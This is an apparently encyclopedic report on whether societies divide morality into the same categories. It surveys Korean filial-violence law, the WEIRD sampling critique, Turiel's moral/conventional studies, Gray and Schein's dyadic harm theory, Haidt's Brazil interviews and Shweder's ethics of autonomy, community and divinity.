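# Cross-cultural variation in moral concepts and whether morality is divided up the same way everywhere

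## What it would mean for morality to be divided up the same way everywhere

People in every known society praise some conduct and condemn other conduct. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people everywhere sort that conduct into the same kinds of right and wrong, or whether each society divides it up in its own way. Writers on the subject often confuse this question with whether societies condemn the same acts.

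Most people in England and most people in South Korea would say it is wrong for a man to hit his father, and he could be prosecuted in either country. In English law the offence is assault, the same as if he had hit a stranger. South Korea's *Criminal Act*, in its 2010 text, has a separate offence for violence against a "lineal ascendant" (a parent, a grandparent or anyone further up the line, on one's own side or one's spouse's). It carries up to five years in prison, compared with up to two for violence against anyone else. The Act makes the same distinction for killing, injury, abandonment, cruelty, confinement and threats. The offence of violence against an ascendant still exists. *If the Father Won't Press Charges, the Prosecution Can't Either* (2026), a post on a Korean law blog, describes a conviction for it that became final in March 2024 and that the Supreme Court has since voided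 because the father had not wanted his child punished.

Korean law seems to treat abandoning a parent as a different kind of wrong from other abandonment, not just a more serious case of it. The wording of the Act allows the view that Koreans see the same wrong here as the English do and only punish it more harshly, since the heavier clause begins from "the crime as referred to in paragraph (1)". But the penalties suggest otherwise. Under the 2010 text, a person who abandoned someone in their legal care faced up to three years in prison, a person who abandoned a parent up to ten, and a parent who abandoned a baby to avoid disgrace only up to two. If the penalties depended on how helpless the victim was, abandoning the baby would carry the longest sentence. They seem to depend instead on what children owe their parents. Imperial Chinese law named this category *buxiao*, lack of filial piety,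 and counted it among the ten gravest crimes. It included both maltreating one's parents and seeking out entertainment while in mourning for them, which no English offence groups together. Statutes are rough evidence of how ordinary people think, and legislators keep old categories long after the public has dropped them. Still, the example shows how two societies could condemn the same act but classify it differently.

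In this report, a *carving* is a way of dividing conduct into moral categories. The term does not cover how much weight people give each category or which acts they condemn.

### Four things "universal" can mean

Someone who calls a value universal may be making any of these claims:

1. *Shared instances.* Every society has some rule or ideal that falls under the value. Every society has, say, some duty toward parents.
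2. *Shared carving.* Societies draw the boundaries between values in the same places, so that the acts one society groups together as harm, other societies group together too.
3. *Shared ranking.* Where values conflict, societies put the same one first.
4. *Shared verdicts.* Societies condemn and permit the same acts.

Shared instances are by far the easiest to establish, partly because the researcher decides how broadly to describe the value. People in England and Korea both recognize duties toward parents, but this doesn't show whether they class "do not hit your parents" as one of those duties or as part of another area of morality.

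Two societies can rank a set of values in the same order only if both have those values, so a shared ranking requires something close to a shared way of dividing up morality. Some theorists assume that the division is shared and look for variation only in how much weight each value gets. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) describes one such proposal, in which every culture has the same five moral principles but gives each its own weight. That may be right, but the claim that all cultures share these five principles is much bolder than the claim that they weight them differently.

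Societies can agree or disagree about particular acts whether or not they share moral categories and rank them the same way. Two societies with the same categories and ranking might still judge an act differently because they disagree about the facts. If both rank harm first but only one believes that curses kill, only that one will treat cursing a neighbor as attempted murder.

The table describes two invented societies, loosely based on the English and the Confucian cases. The third act adapts a dilemma that the psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards used in Kenya and included in her 1985 paper, *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of "Ethical Discourse"*. In the dilemma, a man's brother paid for his schooling but has since had an accident and cannot work. The man cannot afford school fees for both his own son and his brother's child.

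| Act | Society A | Society B | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking one's father | Harm; wrong | Family duty; wrong | Verdict only |
| Killing a traveler for his money | Harm; wrong | Harm; wrong | Category and verdict |
| Paying one's own son's fees and not the nephew's | Family duty; permitted | Family duty; wrong | Category only |
| Going to a party while in mourning for a parent | Taste; permitted | Family duty; wrong | Neither |

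The first two rows show different kinds of agreement, but an interviewer who asked only "is this wrong?" would miss the difference. It appears if the case changes slightly, so that the son raises his hand but does not strike his father, or curses him where nobody can hear. In Society A, the objection weakens because there is less injury. In Society B, most of the objection remains, because the son has failed in what he owes his father whether or not anyone is hurt. Two societies can therefore agree about every act they have discussed so far and still disagree about a new one.

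The question also comes up for artificial intelligence, because developers write rules for AI systems in words such as "harm" and "consent". A system that learns from the text of many societies has to attach some category to each word, and that category then determines how the rule applies to cases the developers never considered. People who believe in "natural abstractions" expect systems that learn in different ways to arrive at the same categories, but whether they would is a separate question.

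### Thin words, thick words and the researcher's words

Philosophers distinguish thin moral concepts from thick ones. Thin concepts, such as "good", "wrong", "permissible" and "ought", only evaluate. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", "honorable" and "unfilial", also describe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk.

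Differences in how societies divide up morality show up mainly in thick moral words, such as "violent" and "unfilial", rather than thin ones, such as "wrong". Two societies might agree that a man was wrong to strike his father, but one would call the act violent and the other unfilial. Much of Western moral philosophy has concentrated on thin words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes, which may be one reason cultures can look closer to agreement than they are. Still, a missing word doesn't imply a missing concept, since an English reader can grasp "unfilial" after one sentence of explanation. The interesting question is which concepts people use to sort conduct, and a dictionary alone can't answer it.

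Even a thin moral word like "immoral" may have more specific content than it seems to. *Culture and morality* (Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2015 study by Buchtel and colleagues in which Westerners were more likely to class harmful behavior, such as murder or discrimination, as immoral, while Chinese participants were more likely to class uncivilized behavior, such as disrespecting one's parents, making loud noises or promiscuity, as immoral. The two groups may have different moralities, or "immoral" and the Chinese word for it may differ somewhat in meaning, so that the participants were answering slightly different questions. Comparing single words cannot show which explanation is right.

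Anthropologists have a pair of terms for the problem, which the linguist Kenneth Pike formed from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Emic categories are those that members of a society use themselves. Etic categories are those that a researcher brings along in order to compare societies. *Buxiao* is emic. "Authority" on a psychologist's questionnaire is etic, at least for most of the people who fill it in. Researchers cannot do without etic categories, because a purely emic description of each society would leave nothing to compare. But an etic category has a way of turning up wherever one looks for it, since every answer has to go in some box. (Statisticians can test whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in different groups, a condition they call measurement invariance.)

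The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's work on moral reasoning shows what can go wrong. He told people short dilemmas, asked what the character should do and why, and scored their reasons on a six-stage scale. The stages rise from fear of punishment, through conformity and social order, to abstract principles of justice. Edwards reports that when researchers used the scale on an Israeli kibbutz, they first scored some residents' collectivist arguments at stage 4 and only later recognized them as stage 5. The scoring manual had no examples of principled reasoning in communal terms. Other researchers started from local categories. Benjamin Lee, working in Taiwan, wrote dilemmas about filial duty, including one that asked whether a filial son should testify against a father who is a communist spy. People of all ages and levels of schooling had plenty to say about it.

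Edwards also offers some direct evidence that people divide up morality differently. She used records of everyday talk among Luo children aged 2 to 12 in Oyugis, Kenya, which the anthropologist Carol Ember's assistants had written down as exactly as they could. From how parents and children corrected one another, she concluded that they treated table manners, proper self-presentation and the duties of age and sex as moral matters, where Americans treat them as convention. The moral domain, the set of matters people regard as moral rather than as custom or taste, thus seemed to be wider in Oyugis. The evidence is only suggestive. Edwards had to infer the category from the scolding, and a sharp scolding may mean only that a rule is important. The American studies she used for comparison also took place mostly in classrooms, and children's manners are corrected differently at school than at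 home.

### What variation does and does not say about relativism

People often mistake the claim that morality varies for the claim that no morality is better than another. Edwards, following the philosopher John Ladd and the anthropologist Melford Spiro, distinguishes two questions. Descriptive relativism concerns whether societies' moral ideas differ so deeply that nobody can compare them outside their original setting. Normative relativism concerns whether moral conflicts between societies can be resolved. Philosophers also use "moral relativism" for the thesis that a moral judgment is true or false only relative to some society's standards.

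Disagreement between societies about morality does not establish that neither side is mistaken. That conclusion requires another, nontrivial premise. People have disagreed for centuries about the causes of disease without anyone concluding that there were no causes. Some moral disagreements also rest on factual ones, as with the curses.

Uniformity would not refute relativism either. If every society divided morality up the same way, the reason might be that humans share an evolved psychology or face the same problems in living together. A relativist could accept all of that and still say that morality is relative to creatures like us.

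Differences in moral concepts give relativists some support that differences in moral verdicts do not, because two people can contradict each other only if they are talking about the same thing. If a son hits his father, and one person says "that was not cruel" while another says "that was unfilial", both may be right, and it is not obvious what they would have to settle. It is unclear how much this helps relativists, though, because both speakers also have views on whether the son may hit his father, and they can contradict each other on that question.

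Edwards thought the evidence leaned against the extreme versions of both descriptive and normative relativism. Her best support comes from two small studies. Among 12 Kipsigis men in a Kenyan village, the six whom neighbors called on to settle disputes gave longer and more general answers about a broken promise than the other six, and paid more attention to how it affected the bond between father and son. Researchers found a similar gap between leaders and non-leaders among 22 men on the coast of Papua New Guinea. So people in unconnected places seem to judge the quality of moral arguments in similar ways. But this finding concerns the form of arguments, and the two groups could still have quite different ideas of what there is to argue about.

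### Whose categories the evidence comes from

Most of what psychologists know about moral categories comes from studying a small and unusual part of humanity. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called this group WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cite Jeffrey Arnett's survey of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of samples came from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

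The proportions have moved only slowly since. A repeat of Arnett's count for 2014 to 2018, reported in *Accelerating the science and practice of psychology beyond WEIRD biases*, found that up to 93% of participants came from WEIRD societies and 62% of samples from the United States. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) found that 67.6% of 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023 were Western. This lower figure is not clear evidence of progress, because the study covered different journals and the articles gave no country for another 13.1% of samples. If most of those were Western too, the share is nearer 80%.

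Henrich and colleagues argue that one could reasonably generalize from a narrow sample given good evidence that people vary little in the matter at hand, or reason to think that the sample sits near the middle of the human range. Their review found that WEIRD participants were often at the edge of the range, in tasks as different as seeing visual illusions and sorting objects into groups. The review also covered moral reasoning, where a survey of studies from 27 countries had found Kohlberg's highest level, reasoning from abstract principles of justice and rights, in every Western urban sample and in no small-scale society. Some of that gap may be an artifact of the scoring method that misclassified the kibbutz residents, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Either way, researchers can't simply assume that everyone does what Western students do.

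The critique does not show that any particular Western category is local. Henrich and colleagues expect humans everywhere to share much of their psychology, and they list cases where tests have supported this. The five-factor structure of personality, for instance, was first found in American samples and reappeared in most of 51 countries. A category that researchers have found only among WEIRD participants might be universal or specific to one kind of society, and the only way to find out is to study other societies with methods that could show it to be absent. In morality, harm is the category that most needs this test. Henrich and colleagues report that typical Western participants judge conduct mainly by harm and justice, while adults in other societies, and religious conservatives in the West, draw on a wider range of principles.

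## The case that harm is the common core of morality

Some psychologists think that moral rules everywhere are basically rules against harming people, and that societies differ mainly in what they believe to be harmful. If so, an English witness and a Korean witness who see a son hit his father share a moral category and differ only over what the son has damaged. Elliot Turiel, an American developmental psychologist, made the modern case for this view based on experiments with children in the 1970s and 1980s. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein have since revised it to rest on perceived harm, which makes it harder to refute and, on one reading, much weaker.

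### What children say about swings and pajamas

Turiel studied under Kohlberg, who held, like the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget before him, that young children understand all rules as things adults impose and enforce. Turiel thought that children distinguish between kinds of rules from early on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that he drew on philosophers to design a test that would show this. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgments are universalizable, which Turiel took to mean that they hold for anyone in similar circumstances, whatever the place or time. Alan Gewirth had argued that nobody can escape a moral obligation by appealing to their own wishes or an institution's practices.

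In a typical interview, the researcher tells a child that one pupil pushed another off a swing, and asks whether that was wrong and why. The researcher also asks whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country. The researcher then asks the same questions about a pupil who came to school in pajamas. Turiel counted a judgment as moral if the child said the act was wrong whatever the authorities allowed and wherever it happened, and as conventional if the child thought that permission or a change of place would make it all right.

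As he expected, most children treated hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things as wrong everywhere, and explained that someone got hurt. They treated chewing gum in class as wrong only where a rule forbade it, and gave the rule or the trouble they would get into as the reason. Most could make this distinction by their fourth birthday. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports that three-year-olds condemn hitting even if teachers or parents allow it, but accept calling a teacher by her first name if she agrees.

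Turiel's explanation of these results also applies to other cultures. A child who sees one pupil hit another can see that it hurts and work out, without an adult's help, that hitting is wrong. Since blows hurt everywhere, children everywhere should arrive at the same moral domain, made up of harm, injustice and the violation of rights. Conventions exist to coordinate people, so they can differ from place to place without anyone being mistaken. Some evidence from outside the American mainstream fits this account. *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* (Haidt, 1992) cites studies that found at least some grasp of convention among children in Korea, Nigeria and the Virgin Islands. Amish-Mennonite adolescents treated many of their own customs, such as women covering their heads, as rules that could change and did not bind outsiders.

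These results show that children distinguish two kinds of rule. It is less clear that harm is the difference between them, because the researchers asked about plain cases of hurting someone and plain cases of breaking a school rule. They left out acts that would have tested the theory, such as those that hurt nobody but appall people anyway. Bentahila and colleagues also object that Turiel assumed everyone divides conduct into the same three domains, the moral, the conventional and the personal, but people disagree about where to put abortion, which some regard as a private decision and others as a grave wrong. A defender of Turiel can answer that both sides have the same three domains and disagree about whether abortion has a victim.

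The philosophers from whom Turiel borrowed his criteria never agreed on them, or on much else about what makes a judgment moral. Hufendiek (2025), in *Questioning origins*, argues that no descriptive concept of morality is uncontroversial, and that anyone who adopts one, for whatever reason, takes on ethical or metaethical assumptions. If she is right, someone who defines morality by harm is relying on such assumptions, not simply discovering where morality ends. Turiel's two formal questions, about authority and about other places, are more useful here than his definition, because a researcher can ask people about any act and see whether only the harmful ones meet both criteria.

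### An agent, a victim and damage in between

The children Turiel studied recognized harm that was actually present, whereas Schein and Gray think harm depends on who is perceiving it. According to their theory, dyadic morality, people carry a rough template of wrongdoing in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable "patient", the one acted on. They judge an act by how well it fits this template, much as they judge whether something is a bird. The closer the fit, the more wrong the act seems, so child abuse seems very wrong and double-parking only slightly. In Schein and Gray's example, readers who learn that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried, condemn him without knowing what the invented verb means.

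Besides causing harm, a moral wrong breaks a norm and arouses bad feeling. Someone who spits into his own soup at a restaurant before eating it breaks a norm and arouses bad feeling, but few people would call that immoral. Schein and Gray think this is because the act has no victim.

According to the theory, perceiving harm in an act leads people to judge it immoral. A congregation might come to condemn gay marriage, for example, after a pastor persuades them that it makes children suffer. Judging an act immoral also leads people to see harm in it. A child whose parents say only that something is wrong may later come to believe it has victims. The two effects strengthen each other, which would explain why people on opposite sides of a moral dispute drift further apart over time.

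Nearly anything can fill the places in the template. The agent may be a person, a company or a god. The patient may be a child, a forest, a nation or a soul, and the damage may be bodily, mental or spiritual. Schein, Ritter and Gray (2016), in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, give the example of Brahmins, members of the Hindu priestly caste, who condemn breaches of funeral protocol that leave Westerners unmoved. The Brahmins believe that the soul of the dead person suffers. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, apply the same idea to political disagreement. In twelve studies, they found that liberals and conservatives differ over who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment, and they group the candidates as the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. These assumptions usually explained the link between a person's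 politics and moral judgments better than moral foundations did. (Moral foundations theory holds that people have several separate, innate starting points for moral intuition, of which care about harm is only one.)

### Flags, dogs and a supermarket chicken

Jonathan Haidt, who later co-founded moral foundations theory, looked for acts that people would condemn even though nobody was hurt. The anthropologist Richard Shweder had already reported that people in an Indian town treated rules about food and dress as binding everywhere, but Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indians saw harm in breaking them. They believed, for instance, that a widow who ate fish would offend her dead husband's spirit. So Haidt asked people directly whether anyone had been hurt.

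With Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, he interviewed 360 people in Recife in Brazil's poor northeast, Porto Alegre in the country's prosperous south, and Philadelphia. Half were children aged 10 to 12 and half were adults aged 19 to 26. In each city, half of each age group was well off and half was poor, which gave twelve groups of thirty. The well-off adults were all university students.

In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the pieces. In another, a son breaks his promise to his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately where nobody can see them. Adults also heard about a man who buys a dead chicken every week and has sex with it before he cooks and eats it. For comparison, everyone heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who ignores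 his school's uniform rule and a man who eats with his hands. (The Philadelphia school board would not allow the kissing story in its public schools, so the poorer children there heard about a boy who makes himself vomit in order to eat more candy.)

After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether it would bother the listener to see it, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. The interviewer ended with Turiel's question about two foreign countries, one where people often did this and one where they never did. Were both customs all right, or was one of them bad?

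In 62% of cases, people said that the act in an offensive story hurt nobody. The table counts only answers from people who saw no victim and said that the act would bother them, and it leaves out the chicken story. It gives the share of these answers that condemned the custom wherever it occurred.

| City | Poorer children | Poorer adults | Well-off children | Well-off adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
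| Recife | 100% | 76% | 85% | 29% |
| Porto Alegre | 89% | 65% | 72% | 19% |
| Philadelphia | 79% | 53% | 35% | 4% |

Among adults, class made more difference than country. Poorer adults were 46 to 49 points more likely than students to universalize their judgment in every city, while the gap between Recife and Philadelphia within a class was about 25 points. In all three cities, 87% of poorer adults gave the same answer to the chicken story, compared with 23% of the students in Philadelphia. Only the three student groups, and children from a progressive private school in Philadelphia, behaved as Turiel predicted. A study that tested only students, as psychology studies often do, would therefore have supported Turiel.

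Some groups drew little distinction even between morals and conventions. Of the poorer children in Recife, 87% said it was bad in any country for a pupil to ignore the uniform rule, and 80% said the same about eating with one's hands. The interviewers had first taught every child that customs can differ between countries and that this is fine.

The question about foreign countries is an imperfect measure, however, because some students may have been reluctant to criticize foreigners, as Haidt recognized. Only 67% of students in Philadelphia and 50% in Recife were willing to call it a bad custom for a child to push another off a swing. The question about interference avoids this problem, and its results are less uniform. Among the cases in the table, 75% of poorer adults in Philadelphia wanted someone to stop or punish the person, compared with 10% of students. In Recife, the figures were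 65% and 51%. Class also overlapped with race in Philadelphia, where every well-off participant was white and every poorer one black. In Porto Alegre, the poorer adults were maids, gardeners and other laborers in the homes of the research assistants' classmates, so they may have had reasons not to seem lax.

Haidt concluded that many people have a wider moral domain than Turiel allowed, including disgust and disrespect. He also doubted the harms that people did mention. Some participants struggled to name a victim, and one suggested that the flag might clog the woman's sink. He compared this to an experiment by Paul Rozin and Carol Nemeroff, in which people refused juice that a cockroach had been dipped in, saying that the cockroach carried germs, and still refused after learning that it was sterile. Being bothered by an act predicted condemnation better than seeing harm in it did. The correlations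 were 0.43 and 0.37, respectively, with how wrong people thought the act was, and 0.30 and 0.21 with whether they universalized. But these differences are small, and harm was clearly related to judgment too.

### Whether purity is really harm

Gray and his colleagues reply that Haidt and those who followed him, not the participants, decided which acts were harmless. Participants often named a victim, and those who named none had time to think before they answered. If people sense harm at once and reason it away afterwards, their considered answer that nobody was hurt is weak evidence that they never sensed any. As evidence that people sense harm quickly, Schein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw suffering in children's faces milliseconds after a prompt about a supposedly harmless wrong such as masturbation.

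Three studies by proponents of this view examine disgust. If disgust makes people condemn an act directly and they think of harms only later, then disgust should predict condemnation about as well after accounting for perceived harm as before. If disgust matters because disgusting things seem harmful, accounting for perceived harm should weaken the link between disgust and condemnation. For gay marriage, sacrilege and various sex acts, the link weakened, and in many cases it disappeared.

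Schein and Gray's own theory provides another explanation of this pattern. They hold that condemning an act makes people see harm in it. If so, ratings of harm partly reflect how much people already condemn the act, and controlling for them would hide the effect of disgust even if disgust came first. Schein and colleagues concede that regressions are not strict causal evidence, but point out that their opponents rely on them too. In the study of gay marriage, they measured harm by whether people believed that the world in general is dangerous, which is different from believing that gay marriage harms someone.

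Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. Telling people that an act made others suffer leads them to condemn it strongly. But disgust from an unrelated source has such a small effect on moral judgment that a meta-analysis could not distinguish it from zero after correcting for unpublished results. This counts against the idea that disgust alone makes an innocent act seem wrong, though disgust at the act itself may still play a part. Few of Gray's critics ever doubted that adding a victim makes an act seem worse.

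Another argument concerns purity, the category to which researchers usually assign wrongs that they think have nothing to do with harm. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, reviewed how psychologists used the term in papers from 1990 to 2019 and counted about nine meanings, ranging from respect for God to not eating gross things. Researchers had classed selling one's soul, keeping an untidy home and deliberately wearing clothes that do not match as impure. Gray and colleagues think these acts have only one thing in common, which is that none of them obviously hurts another person. They found strong evidence that people use the language of purity when they argue about morals, ambiguous evidence that purity's importance varies between cultures, and no good evidence that it has its own psychological mechanism.

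This is a good reason to distrust a questionnaire that reports a single score for purity, but a weaker reason to think that the acts on it are all harms. Purity in this sense is an etic category, and even if psychologists put it together badly, we can't infer anything from that about the categories that particular societies use. The Hebrew Bible, for example, has a category of ritual impurity that covers childbirth and contact with the dead as well as the worship of idols. Much of what falls under it is not a sin and needs only a ritual bath. A category like this can be coherent to the people who live by it without being a category of harm, or even of wrongdoing.

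In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017) report evidence that people judge impurity separately from harm. They suspected that purity matters most in what people do to themselves. In their first study, 526 Americans imagined that they and a friend each had to plunge a hand into a bucket for three seconds. One bucket held painfully hot water that would not burn, and the other held a stranger's sterile urine. People rated choosing the urine for oneself as more wrong than choosing the hot water (4.37 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale). When the choice was for the friend, they tended to rate the hot water worse, though the difference could easily have been chance. However, anyone who took the urine also left the friend with the hot water. A second study avoided this problem by having people judge twenty acts one by one, and it gave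 the same result. Impure acts done to oneself averaged 49 out of 100 for wrongness, and harmful ones averaged 30.

The third study, with 423 Americans, is the most useful for this dispute because it measured harm and impurity together. When people imagined doing something to themselves, each extra point of impurity went with about 0.55 more points of wrongness, holding the harm rating fixed, and each extra point of harm went with 0.47. When they imagined doing it to someone else, the figures were 0.27 for impurity and 0.51 for harm. Some of the results suit the dyadic theory. Harm predicted condemnation in every condition, and people judged acts with a separate victim far more severely than acts against oneself (5.68 against 3.48). But if harm were all that mattered, impurity should have added nothing, and Dungan and colleagues conclude that people are not just basing their judgments on harm.

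The obvious reply for Schein and Gray is that the study defined harm too narrowly. Dungan and colleagues told participants that "harmful" meant how much pain and suffering an act causes, and that "impure" meant how gross and unnatural it is. Someone who believes that selling your soul ruins it might well rate the act low on pain and high on unnaturalness, yet condemn it for the damage to the soul. If spiritual damage counts as harm, the study misclassified some harm as impurity.

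### How much the word "harm" can hold

The dispute therefore depends on how broadly one defines harm. If harm means pain, injury and loss, the claim that all morality is about harm is probably false, given Haidt's findings in Brazil and those of Dungan and colleagues in the United States. If it means any damage people perceive to anyone or anything they think vulnerable, the claim may well be true, but it is much less useful for predicting what people in a given society will condemn.

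Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, take the broad reading. They think people everywhere form perceptions of harm from the same elements, including intention, causation and suffering, and that culture shapes the resulting perceptions. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, presents this view as combining two correct ideas, Turiel's that harm drives moral judgment and Haidt's that moral perceptions are intuitive and differ between cultures. This compromise gives up the most ambitious part of Turiel's theory, that children everywhere would arrive at the same moral domain because they could all see the same injuries. On the newer view, what children see as an injury depends partly on where they grow up.

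Quick tests of perception could, in principle, disprove the broad claim by showing that people condemn acts in which they see no victim even at first glance. The poorer adults of Recife and Porto Alegre would be good subjects, since most of them condemned the offensive acts while denying that anyone was hurt. It would also count against the claim if people saw deliberate harm to an innocent victim and found nothing wrong with it. Haidt mentions the Ilongot of the Philippines, who used to hunt heads. The anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo asked her closest friend among them why it was reasonable to behead complete strangers, and he answered only that it was their custom. A dyadic theorist could say that the Ilongot did not regard strangers as vulnerable in the way their own people were. That may be correct, but nobody could have predicted it from the theory without first asking the Ilongot.

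Schein and Gray also compare moral categories such as loyalty and purity to genres of music, which name varieties of one thing and don't each depend on a separate mechanism. Their theory allows societies to categorize wrongs differently, just as listeners in different places can sort the same songs into different genres. In the case of the son who curses his father where nobody can hear, the theory implies that anyone who condemns him sees a victim, perhaps the father or the family's ancestors, but not that they put the curse in the same category as a physical blow.

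## Shweder's three ethics: autonomy, community and divinity

Richard Shweder, an anthropologist at the University of Chicago, thinks people condemn conduct on three grounds: that it harms someone, that it fails a duty to a group, or that it degrades something sacred. He holds that people everywhere can understand all three, but that societies develop them unevenly, and that secular Western societies have developed mainly the first. Haidt later drew on this scheme for moral foundations theory. Shweder's evidence began with interviews in a Hindu temple town. The best-known dispute about these interviews concerns a widow who eats fish.

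### Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park

In 1987 Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller published a study comparing Bhubaneswar, a temple town in the eastern Indian state of Orissa, with Hyde Park, the neighborhood around the University of Chicago. They interviewed children aged 5 to 13 and adults of both sexes (Shweder 2012, online edition of *Culture and moral development*). The Indians came from Brahmin and "Untouchable" families, at the top and bottom of the caste order, and the Americans from Jewish and Christian families.

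The researchers did fieldwork to learn which rules mattered in Bhubaneswar, then wrote cases about someone breaking a rule. Some cases were particular to India, such as a widow eating fish, someone eating beef, or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. Others would have been familiar in Chicago too, such as a father breaking a promise to his son, a passer-by ignoring an accident victim, or someone cutting in line for a movie. The researchers asked versions of Turiel's questions about each case: how serious the breach was, whether people could change the rule, and whether it held everywhere.

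In Bhubaneswar, people judged many breaches of custom to be more serious than acts Turiel would have called moral violations. Brahmin children ranked the eldest son's haircut among the most serious offenses. The Americans objected mainly to acts that hurt or cheated somebody, and saw the widow's diet as arbitrary custom. According to Haidt, every Indian group treated all the rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal, unalterable obligations, whereas the Americans treated some of them as conventions.

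Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a social convention, because they saw the social order as a moral order. If that is right, certain societies teach the distinction that the children Turiel studied drew between hitting and wearing pajamas to school, rather than every child discovering it. The researchers proposed replacing Turiel's account with a "social communication" theory, in which children learn what is moral from the people around them, who show by what they say and do which rules are sacred and which are trivial.

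Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that the questions seemed to be flawed. Shweder's team had found very little conventional thinking among the Americans, though Turiel and his colleagues regularly found a great deal of it. Perhaps the interview discouraged such answers in both places, and other questions would have brought them out. This is a good objection to the claim that people in Bhubaneswar have no concept of convention, but it does less to explain why they considered a haircut so serious.

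### Three pictures of the person

In 1997 Shweder, Nancy Much, Mahapatra and Larry Park published an analysis of the explanations that Hindu informants had given for their verdicts. They identified the themes in these explanations and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which starts with each theme in its own group and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until all the themes form a single tree. The researcher then decides where to cut the tree. Shweder and his colleagues found three main branches, which they called the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. Each ethic assumes a different view of what a person is.

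| Ethic | What a person is | Typical terms | Example of a wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | An individual with preferences, needs and rights | Harm, rights, fairness, freedom | A girl pushes a boy off a swing |
| Community | The holder of a role in a family, group or nation | Duty, respect, loyalty, obedience | A son abandons his aged father |
| Divinity | A soul in a sacred order | Sin, purity, pollution, sanctity | A Hindu eats beef |

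Psychologists usually take categories found among Westerners and look for them elsewhere. Shweder's team instead drew its categories from the talk of Hindus. The result is informative about the West as well, since that talk included a cluster of reasons about individuals and their rights. But the categories are not purely emic, because the researchers chose the themes and decided where to cut the cluster tree. Shweder had also described three "codes" of moral discourse in 1990, based partly on other anthropologists' work, so he had some idea of what he would find.

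The three ethics classify the reasons people give for their moral judgments, so the same act can be judged under any of them. If a terminally ill man wants to end his life, someone who thinks he should be allowed to because nobody should have to bear such pain is using the ethic of autonomy. Someone who asks what he owes his children is using the ethic of community, and someone who says that God gave him his life and will take it back in due course is using the ethic of divinity. One person might give all three reasons in a single conversation. Even if people everywhere recognize the same three ethics, then, they need not put the same acts under each. A Brahmin could condemn the eldest son's haircut under the ethic of community, as disrespect to his father, or under the ethic of divinity, as a ritual offense.

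### Goods that every society can recognize

Shweder calls himself a moral realist, meaning that he thinks some things are good whatever a given society believes. He thinks there are several such goods and that they conflict. For example, a society has to trade off young people's freedom to choose their own spouses against their parents' authority. No society can fully achieve every good, so each specializes, and its members become fluent in one or two of the ethics and less practiced in the rest.

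Shweder thinks a custom is open to criticism unless it serves some real good, which an outsider could come to appreciate. A relativist would say instead that Hindu rules are right for Hindus because Hindus accept them. Shweder also disagrees with Kohlberg, who thought that people who reason from duty and tradition have not yet reached the highest stages of moral development. Shweder does not see a Brahmin who reasons from duty as being at an earlier stage on the way to becoming a liberal. Of the four senses of "universal", he accepts shared instances and, at a very general level, something like a shared carving, but not shared rankings or verdicts.

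*Morality in Culture* (2025), a handbook chapter, develops this kind of realism. On this account, moral absolutes are abstract forms that give any genuinely moral tradition its basic structure, and each tradition fills them out in its own way. The chapter's examples include what Brahmin Hindus and secular Westerners think a widow should do, and the conflict between Native American whalers and anti-whaling protesters.

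Very abstract goods pose a problem because almost any custom can be described as serving one of them. Shweder acknowledges this objection in the title of a 2004 essay, where he asks of his own kind of realism, "Is it just a list of empty truisms?" The three ethics would be more informative if we knew what could count against them. One possibility is a society where people never give one of the three kinds of reasons. Another is a common type of moral reason that fits none of them, perhaps one based on wrongs to nature. For example, it is hard to classify the reasoning of someone who thinks it wrong to destroy an uninhabited island and mentions no owner, community or god.

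### The widow who eats fish

Turiel, Killen and Helwig also pointed out that people in Bhubaneswar object to widows eating fish because they believe it stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so that a widow who eats it will act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans also think it wrong to insult one's spouse. The two groups may therefore share a moral principle and disagree about what fish does and whether the dead can take offense. If so, Shweder compared two different acts that merely look alike, so he did not show that morality covers more in India than in Chicago.

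The widow would then be like the neighbor who curses, and Edwards notes that such moral conflicts might be resolvable. If Turiel is right, a Brahmin who stopped believing in the effects of fish, or in the husband's spirit, should also stop objecting to widows eating fish.

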